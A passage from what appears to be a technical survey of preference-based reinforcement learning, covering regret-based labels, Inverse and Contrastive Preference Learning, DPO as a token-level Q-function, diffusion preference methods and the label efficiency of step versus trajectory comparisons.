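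The usual two-stage method treats the function it fits as a reward. Knox et al. (2023) examine the consequences of this when the labels actually reflect regret, so that the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage.

Using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so the best possible return from any state is 0. Since all states have the same best possible return, the agent does best by picking the action with the highest immediate reward. This is true for every γ, so the learner's choice of γ doesn't matter. The resulting policy is optimal for the discount factor that the labels reflect, even if the designer wanted a different one.

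Learning can even become faster, because the immediate reward already contains all the information needed to act well. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error, in 100 small grid worlds. It needed less experience when the true reward was replaced with the optimal advantage, or with an advantage function fitted to 100,000 noise-free comparisons.

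Using fitted advantages as rewards can produce the wrong policy when their maximum is not zero in every state. In the two-decision task, values of −1.5 for "good" and −3.5 for "bad" predict the same labels in s1 as 1 and −1 do. If an agent uses −1.5 and −3.5 as rewards, along with 0.4 for "wait" and −0.4 for "take", its return for "wait, then good" is 0.4 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.95. It therefore prefers "take", which ends the task immediately with a return of −0.4. Picking the action with the highest fitted value in each state would still give the best policy.

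In their experiments, Knox and colleagues found this bias for or against ending the task. They looked at loops, sequences of actions that return the agent to the state where the loop began. If the learned rewards in some loop sum to a positive number, an agent without discounting can repeat it forever and will avoid finishing. If the sum is negative for every loop, the agent will finish even when it should keep going.

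They tested the idea in 1,080 training runs on 90 grid worlds, with 10 to 1,000 comparisons of segments one or two steps long. In all but 75 runs, using the fitted function as a reward performed the same as picking the action with the highest fitted value. The loop totals predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs, and both methods were close to optimal in the other two. When the researchers subtracted each state's highest value, so that the maximum in every state was zero, the two methods performed identically.

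That correction is safe only if the labels reflect regret. If they reflect rewards, it may change the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest a milder remedy, including comparisons that show the agent staying in a terminal state with no further reward. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the maxima closer to zero but not all the way. A computer generated all the labels from the regret model, so the experiments show how harmful the mistake is but not how often human labels would lead to it.

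The paper also reinterprets how developers train chatbots. The usual methods fit a "reward" to comparisons of replies and then treat each reply as a separate decision, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation if the fitted function is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the score already includes those effects and the method is sound.

### Fitting action values to segment comparisons

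The implied reward also makes it possible to train a Q-function on labels that reflect rewards. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the standard assumption that people compare segments by their summed rewards. They replace each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], so that the only function to fit is Q:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(Σ [Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]] over ξ₁ − Σ [Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]] over ξ₂)

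The substitution loses no information. For a fixed policy and γ below 1, each reward function corresponds to exactly one action-value function, and the Bellman equation converts either into the other. The method, known as IPL, therefore needs no separate reward model. It alternates between three updates:

1. Adjust Q so that its implied rewards predict the segment labels.
2. Adjust V towards the value of a better policy, using both the labelled segments and any unlabelled transitions.
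3. Train the policy to favour actions whose Q is high compared with V.

Such a fit still needs a normalisation. Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but in a task that never ends it changes every action value by that constant divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every action value by 100. Hejna and Sadigh penalise the squares of the implied rewards, which keeps those rewards close to zero and makes the solution unique. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 73.6 to 10.4 on one walking task and from 57.6 to 13.8 on one robot-arm task.

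They tested IPL on eight datasets with human labels, four from simulated walking robots and four from a simulated robot arm. Each had 100 or 500 comparisons of segments 50 or 100 steps long. The main rival was a conventional reward model followed by the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Another was Preference Transformer, whose larger reward model looks at the history as well as the current state. The scores are averages over five runs:

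| Dataset | True reward | Reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 83.1 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 73.6 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay data | 73.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert data | 107.8 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift a cube, skilled operators | 96.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift a cube, mixed operators | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
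| Move a can, skilled operators | 74.5 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Move a can, mixed operators | 56.3 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |

Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal to or better than the conventional reward model on six of the eight datasets, but this includes near-ties. IPL had the higher average on only two, and its mean over all eight was 79.2, against 83.7 for the reward model. It beat Preference Transformer on five datasets with less than a tenth of the parameters. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, against 8.2 for the reward model.

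In a second test, on five robot-arm tasks with computer-generated labels, neither IPL nor the reward model was consistently better. The case for IPL is therefore its simplicity and consistency, not better policies. Hejna and Sadigh also report that training is sometimes unstable because the implied rewards keep changing while the policy learns from them.

IPL produces a Q-function with a definite level, but that level depends on a penalty that pushes rewards towards zero, even if the true rewards are far from it. The designer also has to choose γ. If IPL were applied to step-level comparisons, it would treat each label as a judgement about immediate rewards, which would be wrong if the annotators also considered later consequences.

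### Estimating a policy's return from preferences

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy generated. It is useful when running the evaluated policy would be expensive or dangerous, as in medicine. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proves the first error bounds for off-policy evaluation from preferences instead of observed rewards.

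Their labels compare immediate rewards, not action values. At each time step, a person chooses among two state-action pairs, which may come from different states, and a third, fixed pair whose reward is assumed to be 0. The comparisons across states link the rewards at that time step, and the fixed pair sets their level, so no offset remains. The scale comes from assuming a choice consistency of 1.

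The method also needs a separate set of transitions, since the preference data contain no next states. It works backwards from the last step of a task with H steps and no discounting:

1. Fit a reward function for the current step to the preferences by maximum likelihood.
2. Subtract the fitted reward of the fixed pair, so that its reward is exactly 0.
3. For each recorded transition, add the fitted reward to the average value of the target policy's actions in the next state, using the Q-function from the following step.
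4. Fit the current step's Q-function to these sums by regression, then move one step earlier.
5. After the first step, average the fitted values over the starting states and the target policy's actions.

The regression in the fourth step keeps the later Q-function fixed. This matters when next states are random, as Rawat and Rust explain. If a learner adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation at once, using one sampled next state per record, it also reduces the variance of the next state's value, which pulls the fit away from the true action values.

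Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the expected error in the estimated return is at most

H κ₁ e_T + H (κ₁ + κ₂) e_P

Here e_T is the error from learning values from the transitions, and e_P is the error from learning rewards from the preferences. Both shrink with more data. The factors κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far the states and actions in the transition data and the preference data, respectively, differ from those the target policy would visit. The two mismatches add instead of multiplying, so poor coverage in one dataset does not magnify poor coverage in the other. But both factors are sums over the H steps, so the bound grows with H² even when the data match perfectly.

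Li and colleagues conclude that a small set of preferences can be enough when rewards are simpler to learn than the effects of actions, and suggest that this explains why modest amounts of feedback work in practice. The theorem is consistent with that explanation, but the paper does not test it in experiments.

The method can rank policies in the wrong order if the annotators consider future rewards. In the undiscounted two-decision task, "wait" has a Q* of 2 and "take" has a Q* of 1. If the labels in s0 follow these values and "wait" is the fixed pair, the method gives "take" a reward of −1 instead of 1. It then adds the future reward in s1 to the policies that wait, although the labels already reflect it. The estimated return is −1 for "take" and 0 for "wait, then bad", which reverses their true order.

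### Why choices seldom reveal the discount factor

All these calculations take γ as known. An annotator's choices depend on it, so it might seem possible to estimate it from the labels. In the two-decision task, suppose the labels show that "wait" is worth 0.8 more than "take" and "good" is worth 2 more than "bad", and that "bad" gives a reward of 0. If the labels follow Q*, the immediate reward for waiting minus that for taking must be 0.8 − 2γ:

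| Assumed γ | Reward for "wait" minus reward for "take" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1 |

Every row predicts the same labels, so we cannot tell from the labels whether an annotator ignores the future and likes waiting or cares about the future and dislikes waiting.

The problem is general. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that for any discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, some set of rewards fits the observed choices perfectly. Economists often just fix a plausible value, such as 0.95.

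More information about rewards can narrow the range. Abbring and Daljord study exclusion restrictions, assumptions that two situations have the same immediate reward but different prospects. One of their examples comes from US prescription-drug insurance. Patients in one study paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future buys the same amount until the price rises, while one who looks ahead cuts back before reaching the limit. If a drug is equally useful before and after the cutback, the size of the cutback is evidence about γ.

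One such restriction is often not enough to determine γ. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two choices in which γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit the same data. A small γ with a large difference in prospects can produce the same behaviour as a large γ with a small difference, and the difference in prospects depends on γ. They prove that, under a mild condition on the data, only finitely many values of γ outside a narrow range near 1 can fit. In some simpler problems, such as deciding when to stop or when to replace a machine, only one value fits.

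A designer with a simulator could create an exclusion restriction. Suppose a second version of the two-decision task differs only in that "good" gives 3 instead of 2. The gap between "good" and "bad" grows from 2 to 3, and the gap between "wait" and "take" grows from 0.8 to 1.7. Dividing the second increase, 0.9, by the first, 1, gives γ = 0.9. The choice consistency cancels in the division if it is the same in all four states.

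The estimate of γ would be imprecise, though. With 1,000 labels in each of the four states, its standard error would be about 0.2, so the data could not reliably distinguish 0.9 from 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 400,000 labels in total. Precision matters in long tasks because a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but less than 1% at γ = 0.95.

One common departure from exponential discounting is present bias, an extra discount on all later rewards on top of the usual per-step discount. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses pairs of exclusion restrictions to separate the two discount factors. Choices in the second period reveal the weight people place on the third, which is the product of the two factors, and choices in the first period provide another equation.

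If the annotators discount differently than the agent should, the designer has to recover the rewards using the annotators' discounting, then calculate new action values with the γ chosen for the agent.

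## Policies trained so that their probabilities encode action values

A designer who wants an agent to act well but doesn't need to know its returns can apply the pairwise loss directly to the policy, without a separate Q-function. These methods modify the reinforcement-learning problem so that the best policy's probabilities depend directly on the action values.

### A bonus for random choices

The entropy of a policy in a state, which also appeared in the economists' models of observed choices, is

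H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds λ times the entropy to every reward, so the agent maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) + λH(π(· | s_t)))]

The temperature λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to keep its choices random. The best policy for this objective is called soft-optimal. Its action values, which include the bonuses from later steps, are the soft-optimal Q*, and they determine its probabilities:

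π(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s, b)/λ)

The denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when two actions are compared:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)] / λ

If one action is worth λ more than another, the policy picks it about 2.7 times as often. In the two-decision task with γ = 0.9, the soft-optimal policy changes with the temperature as follows:

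| λ | Soft value of "wait" | Soft value of "take" | Chance of "wait" | Chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1 | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 1 | 71% | 88% |
| 5 | 4.11 | 1 | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 5, most of the value of waiting comes from the bonus for choosing at random in s1. A large enough bonus can change which action is better. At γ = 0.4, ordinary Q* is 1 for "take" and 0.8 for waiting, but with λ = 2 the soft value of waiting rises to 1.05, above the value of taking. Soft-optimal values are close to ordinary ones only when λ is small compared with the differences in return.

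### The loss and theorem behind Dual-Feedback Actor

Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), the 2025 algorithm of Khorasani and colleagues, puts log-probabilities where the Bradley–Terry formula normally has scores:

P(a+ ≻ a− | s) = σ(α[log π(a+ | s) − log π(a− | s)])

Training minimises the usual pairwise loss over the step-level records. The designer chooses the exponent α, which sets how strongly a difference in log-probability counts as a preference.

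Khorasani and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the soft-optimal policy with λ = α/β. The argument is short. If labels follow Q* with choice consistency β, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts every preference probability correctly, which requires

α[log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]

for every pair of actions. This fixes the log-probabilities up to a constant in each state, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant. This doesn't reveal the true offsets c(s), though. It only picks one convention for them.

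Suppose again that 69% of labels in s0 prefer "wait". The fitted policy waits 69% of the time with α = 1 and 99.97% of the time with α = 0.1. By choosing α, the designer therefore decides how sharply the policy follows the labels, but can't tell what temperature this corresponds to without knowing β.

The first assumption is that labels follow the soft-optimal Q*. These values depend on λ, so α has to match the temperature built into the labels. People have no obvious reason to include an entropy bonus in their judgements. If their labels follow ordinary Q* with β = 1, a policy trained with α = 1 waits 69% of the time, compared with 71% for the soft-optimal policy. The mismatch is harmless here, but it would matter in cases like the one at γ = 0.4, where the bonus changes which action is better.

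The second assumption is that the pairs of actions are a uniform random sample. Khorasani and colleagues assume this to simplify the analysis. In practice, they suggest weighting each pair by the inverse of its frequency. The third assumption is that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A table can match all the probabilities exactly, so uneven sampling does little harm if there is enough data and the comparisons link all the actions. A neural network may have to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and then the frequency of each pair matters.

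### What the DFA experiments tested

The first experiment used six simulated control tasks, including a walking humanoid, a hopping robot and a swimming snake. The comparison method was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that solves the entropy-regularised problem with numerical rewards. DFA also trained a critic on the rewards, then used it to produce 256 comparisons for each update:

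1. Draw a state from the stored experience, along with the action the agent took there.
2. Find the most similar other state in the store and take the action recorded for it.
3. Ask the critic for the value of both actions in the first state.
4. Record the action with the higher value as preferred, and update the policy with the pairwise loss.

DFA matched or exceeded SAC's returns over ten million interactions with each environment and five runs, and its learning curves were smoother. On one task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the researchers found no settings with which SAC learned at all, while DFA found a good policy. DFA took longer to run, for example 8 hours on the pendulum task compared with 6.5 for SAC.

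The experiment by Khorasani and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that numerical rewards can be dropped once the preferences agree with the optimal action values, because the critic that produced the preferences relied on those rewards. The labels also violate the theorem's first assumption because they always favor the higher-valued action, however small the gap, whereas Bradley–Terry labels would sometimes favor the lower-valued one. With labels like these, the loss keeps falling as the policy favors the preferred action more strongly. The policy learns which action the critic ranks higher, but its log-probabilities no longer measure the difference in value.

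In the second experiment, DFA saw no numerical rewards, but the labels it learned from compared whole trajectories. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps, collecting random rewards, and 40% of its moves went in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Simulated annotators compared trajectories by total reward under the Bradley–Terry model, and each label was the majority vote of 500 annotators. DFA learned faster and reached higher returns than a reward model followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the reward model had 400,000 steps of experience. It performed nearly as well as an algorithm that knew the true rewards. The researchers report the same pattern on larger grids and with fewer annotators.

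To learn from trajectories, DFA sums the log-probabilities of the actions in each one. Khorasani and colleagues link this version to the step-level theorem by cancelling the state values along a trajectory. The cancellation is exact only if every action has a deterministic outcome, which isn't true on a grid that reverses 40% of moves. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that grid, and the good results there are only empirical evidence for the method.

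The results of the grid experiment also depended strongly on α. The best value was 0.001, while α = 1 gave almost no learning. At α = 10⁻⁸ the policy was too random, although under the theorem a smaller α should make it less random. This is probably because the gradient of the loss is proportional to α, so training barely changes the policy when α is tiny.

Neither experiment used step-level labels from people, so it remains open how well DFA handles the kind of data its main theorem describes.

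### Contrastive Preference Learning

The same substitution had already appeared in a method for segments. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, under which people prefer the segment with the higher sum of optimal advantages. In the entropy-regularised problem, the advantage of an action is λ log π*(a | s). Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) therefore replaces each advantage with a log-probability:

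P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(Σ_t γ^t λ log π(a_t | s_t) over ξ₁ − Σ_t γ^t λ log π(a_t | s_t) over ξ₂)

For two segments of length one that share a state, each sum has a single term, and the formula becomes

P(a+ ≻ a− | s) = σ(λ[log π(a+ | s) − log π(a− | s)])

This is DFA's loss with λ in place of α. The discount factor does not appear because it affects such labels only through the advantages. For longer segments, CPL requires knowing the annotator's γ, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation.

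CPL trains only a policy, whereas Inverse Preference Learning also needs a Q-function and a state-value function. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy given unlimited data from the regret model. With any amount of data, the learned policy is soft-optimal for some reward function. This second guarantee is weak because every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for a reward equal to λ times its own log-probabilities.

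CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. The labels compared 64-step segments using an expert policy's value estimates. With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to object positions, CPL beat a reward model followed by offline reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. When both methods learned from camera images, they performed about equally with this kind of data, but CPL used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. CPL did relatively better when each segment appeared in more comparisons.

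A smaller test used 100 or 500 human labels for each dataset. Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict preferences between whole segments, then used it to produce more labels for CPL:

| Dataset | Reward model | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
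| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL's poor result on the Walker replay data may come from the labels, which one person produced using rules planned in advance. Those rules may not have followed regret.

### A language model's scores as action values

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this family. It penalises a language model for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. For a prompt x and two responses y+ and y−, it predicts

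P(y+ ≻ y− | x) = σ(λ log[π(y+ | x)/π_ref(y+ | x)] − λ log[π(y− | x)/π_ref(y− | x)])

Hejna and colleagues derive this formula as a special case of the regret model in which a whole response is one action. Each segment has length one, the compared segments share a state, and the task ends after one action, so the action value equals the reward for the response.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same loss can also be interpreted with each token as an action. The state is the text so far, and choosing a token adds it to the text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that defines the soft-optimal policy. The logits are therefore a soft-optimal Q-function for some reward function, however the model was trained. As with other fits, the offset in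 each state is arbitrary.

Preference training has to make that reward function match the labels. With no discounting, the Bellman equation gives the reward for one token as

r(s, a) = λ log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding this up over a response cancels all the state values except the prompt's, which cancels when the two responses are compared because they share the prompt. This leaves the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, which equals the log-ratio of the whole response, so the token-level derivation gives exactly the DPO loss. The derivation depends on each added token having only one possible outcome. Rafailov and colleagues note that the Q-function interpretation does not generally hold in continuous spaces.

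Labels for whole responses can in principle reveal the value of each token, because a model that learns the right probability for every complete response also has the right probability for every token. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the model has to generalise. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. A DPO-trained model gave low scores to the changed words and similar scores to the rest. The result is encouraging, but the researchers call for a larger study. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) also uses a DPO-trained model to estimate how much each token contributes, though the estimates depend on the quality of the training data.

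If a policy's probabilities encode action values, searching for a likely response should also find a good one. In a test on 256 prompts, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as the search exploiting errors in the learned reward.

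The scores can also mislead if they are read as absolute rather than relative values. Developers usually create the reference by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. The average log-ratio over such samples is never positive, and it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. The scores of preferred responses therefore tend to fall during DPO training, even while their margin over the scores of rejected responses grows.

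### Spreading one judgement over the steps of image generation

A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, treat this as a multi-step decision problem. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image.

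D3PO updates the model one step at a time with a DPO-style loss, because applying DPO to a whole chain of steps would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. People compare only the final images, since they can't judge half-finished ones that still look like noise. D3PO then treats every step leading to the preferred image as better than the matching step in the other run, so with 20 steps, each judgement yields 20 training examples.

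In the two-decision task, suppose an annotator always prefers the run with the higher return, and compares "wait, then bad" with "take". The annotator prefers "take", and spreading that label counts the loss against "wait" even though "bad" caused it. Averaging over many runs reduces this error. If the agent chooses "good" with probability p, the annotator prefers "wait" to "take" in a share p of comparisons, so most labels favour "wait" when p is above 50%. Its action value is higher than that of "take" only when p is above 56%, so the spread labels give the wrong order only when p is between 50% and 56%. As with any labels from single rollouts, the error would be larger if one action had rare but very good outcomes.

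The two runs are also in different states after the first step. They start from the same noise, so only the first step gives a true step-level comparison. The correct identity is Q(s, a) = λ log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + V(s), but Yang and colleagues leave out V(s). This makes no difference when the states are the same, because V(s) cancels. When the states differ, a good step from an unpromising image can be ranked below a poor step from a promising one.

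Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, tested the assumption that two noisy images rank in the same order as the final images they produce. They define the value of a noisy image as the average reward of all the final images it could lead to, and show examples in which the two orders are reversed. They also analyse the gradient of D3PO's loss and find that when the two runs are at different but related noisy images, part of the update can push the model towards the rejected image.

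Ren and colleagues' alternative, TailorPO, generates two candidates from the same noisy image, estimates the value of each, trains on that comparison and continues from the better one. In their experiments, it achieved higher reward scores than earlier preference methods. However, because the candidates share a starting point, they can be too similar for the model to learn much from comparing them. When the reward function is differentiable, Ren and colleagues use its gradient to widen the gap by raising the better candidate's value.

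Other researchers have identified the same problem. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls constant preferences across all steps a key limitation of D3PO and a similar method. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) also objects to copying the final label to every step. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) judges noisy images with a model that can process them directly.

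The assumption is false for many individual steps, but labels based on it still carry enough information for D3PO to improve the model. When the preferred image was the one with the smaller file, the larger file or the higher score from an aesthetic model, D3PO did nearly as well as methods that used those file sizes or scores directly. In a test with human labels, 16 people compared pairs of images by how well they matched the prompt, with 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Other raters then compared the results of four methods. D3PO received 55.7% of their preferences, the next best method 18.7% and the original model 14.7%.

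Researchers still commonly treat image generation as a decision problem. *VGGRPO* (2026) does the same for video and also scores only the finished sample, but it trains on numerical rewards instead of preferences.

### Preferred actions for diffusion policies

Diffusion models can also control robots, by turning random noise into an action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare finished actions instead of denoising steps, so both options share the robot's state and no label needs spreading. Their method learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards:

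1. Train a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour in the dataset.
2. Train a critic on the recorded rewards.
3. In each recorded state, draw several actions from the imitation model and select one, favouring those with high critic values.
4. Use the critic to compare the selected action with the recorded one.
5. Train the policy on the comparison with a DPO-style loss, using the imitation model as the reference.

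Sampling from the imitation model keeps the candidates close to the recorded actions, where the critic is more reliable. To allow for remaining errors, Zhang and colleagues assume that each label is wrong with a small probability. If that probability is 10%, the loss for a pair is lowest at a predicted preference of 90%, so training doesn't push the preference to 100%. But the target is 90% whether the gap in value is small or large, so these log-probabilities also reflect the order of the action values better than the size of the gaps between them.

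The method matched or outperformed earlier methods on a standard set of simulated tasks. The gains were clearest in kitchen and maze tasks where rewards are rare. As in DFA's control experiments, the preferences came from a critic trained on rewards, so the results support using the loss to improve a policy, but not to replace rewards.

### What a policy does not record

A trained policy doesn't show whether a state is good or bad. A designer with a separate critic can check the critic's predictions against observed returns and notice, for example, that it overvalues a dangerous state. With only a policy, the designer has to run the agent or reconstruct the returns from the policy's log-probabilities, which requires knowing the discount factor and the transitions.

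A reference policy makes the trained policy's probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose the reference chooses "take" in s0 90% of the time, "wait" is worth 0.8 more according to the labels, and λ is 1. The trained policy then chooses "wait" only 20% of the time, so its most likely action is still the worse one. The preference for "wait" becomes visible only after dividing the trained policy's probabilities by the reference's. The reference also has to give every useful action some probability, since the trained policy never takes an action to which the reference gives zero probability.

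Actions missing from the data are a more serious problem. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which annotators compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with 10%, 10% and 80%, which usually takes the action that nobody has evaluated.

Their remedy multiplies the rejected segment's log-probabilities by a number below 1, so that the loss falls when both compared actions become more likely. With a multiplier of 0.5 and λ = 1, the average loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, whereas the plain loss is 0.69 for both. The change keeps the agent close to the data, but the exact relationship between log-probabilities and advantages no longer holds. It also discourages an unseen action even when that action is the best one.

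*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends CPL to tasks where the agent must also be safe. Besides comparing segments, annotators mark each one as safe or unsafe. The method, PreSa, scores a segment by summing the log-ratios of the policy's action probabilities to those of a reference policy. It learns from the preferences under the constraint that safe segments score above average and unsafe ones below. In simulated control tasks with synthetic and human feedback, it learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed methods that had the true rewards and costs. Because the log-ratios have to reflect both reward and safety, a low probability may mean that an action is unsafe, that it earns little reward, or both.

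## How much data step and trajectory comparisons need

Dual-Feedback Actor and Contrastive Preference Learning can both learn from comparisons of single actions or of longer behaviour. Which kind a designer should collect depends partly on how many labels each requires. Theoretical results from 2023 strongly favoured step-level comparisons, but later results have narrowed the difference.

### What one label reveals

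A learner has to work out which actions were responsible for a good or bad outcome, which is called the credit assignment problem. In a task with 20 steps where the agent goes left or right at each step, and each choice affects only the reward at that step, the learner has to find 20 reward differences. A trajectory-level label depends on the sum of these differences over all the steps where the two trajectories disagree. If an annotator prefers one trajectory, that sum is probably positive, but the preferred trajectory may still contain several wrong turns. A step-level label gives evidence about only one of the 20 differences.

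Trajectory-level labels can still be more efficient. Suppose the better direction earns 0.1 more at every step, β is 1, and the designer wants to estimate each difference with a standard error of 0.05. Step-level comparisons require about 1,600 labels for each of the 20 steps, or 32,000 in total. If annotators instead compare random trajectories with their mirror images, which go the other way at every step, about 1,700 labels are enough because each one carries information about all 20 differences. Maximum likelihood can separate the differences because the directions vary independently from pair to pair.

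This calculation assumes that annotators judge a sum of 20 rewards as consistently as a single reward, and that the trajectories vary enough to provide adequate coverage.

### Coverage of actions and of trajectories

Coverage compares the data with what the target policy would do. For single actions, the usual measure is

C_sa = max over h, s, a of d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

where d_h(s, a) is the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) is the probability of the same event in the data. For trajectories, it is

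C_traj = max over τ of d(τ) / μ(τ)

A value of 1 means the data match the target policy, and larger values mean worse coverage. If the data in the 20-step task come from random choices, each action appears half the time, so C_sa is 2 for a policy that always takes the correct turn. But only one trajectory in 2²⁰ takes all 20 correct turns, so C_traj is about a million. A dataset of 10,000 random trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing that trajectory.

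The learner doesn't need to see the best trajectory if it can work out the value of each action from other trajectories. Whether it can depends on how the actions are combined. Suppose a task has two steps, and the data contain only "left, right" and "right, left", equally often:

| Trajectory | Share of the data | Return if left earns 1 and right 0 | Return if right earns 1 and left 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
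| left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

C_sa is still 2, but every comparison is between trajectories with equal returns, so annotators choose at random regardless of which direction is better. No number of trajectory-level labels can reveal the best policy, but a few dozen step-level labels at either step probably would.

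### The lower bounds for trajectory comparisons

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. Their first lower bound concerns datasets with good coverage of states and actions. For any C above 1, there are tasks and datasets with C_sa of at most C on which every algorithm loses at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1 in expected return. The bound does not depend on the number of labels, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce the loss below it.

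The second lower bound applies when the trajectory coverage C_traj is at most C. With N labels, the worst-case loss is then at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/N). Getting within ε of the best return can therefore take about C/ε² labels when C is large. Since C_traj can equal C_sa raised to the power of the number of steps, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

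The same paper gives an algorithm that nearly matches the second bound. It fits a reward function to the trajectory comparisons, keeps every candidate that explains the labels almost as well as the best fit, and picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy. It needs a reference because comparisons give information only about differences in return. If the reference is the policy that generated the data, the learned policy is unlikely to be worse than it. The number of labels needed can also be much smaller than C_traj implies when the reward function is simple, such as a weighted sum of known features. Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for practical use.

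### The guarantee for action comparisons

For step-level comparisons, Zhan and colleagues assume that labels follow differences in Q*. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. For each time step, fit an advantage function to the labels by maximum likelihood.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest fitted advantage.

The algorithm needs neither a reward function nor the transitions. The data must cover the states that the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there, and every action must have some chance of being shown to annotators as an alternative. Designers can usually choose which alternatives to show, even when they can't control which states appear. For tasks with many steps, the linear estimator of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao required good coverage of all feature directions.

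The number of labels depends on how often the best action is nearly tied with another. Zhan and colleagues assume that, along the optimal policy's path, the probability that a worse action comes within α of the best one is at most (α/g)^k, where g and k are positive constants. A larger k means that near-ties are rarer:

| Near-ties | Labels per time step for an error of ε |
|---|---|
| k = 1 | proportional to 1/ε³ |
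| k = 2 | proportional to 1/ε² |
| None (a fixed gap between the best action and the rest) | proportional to 1/ε |

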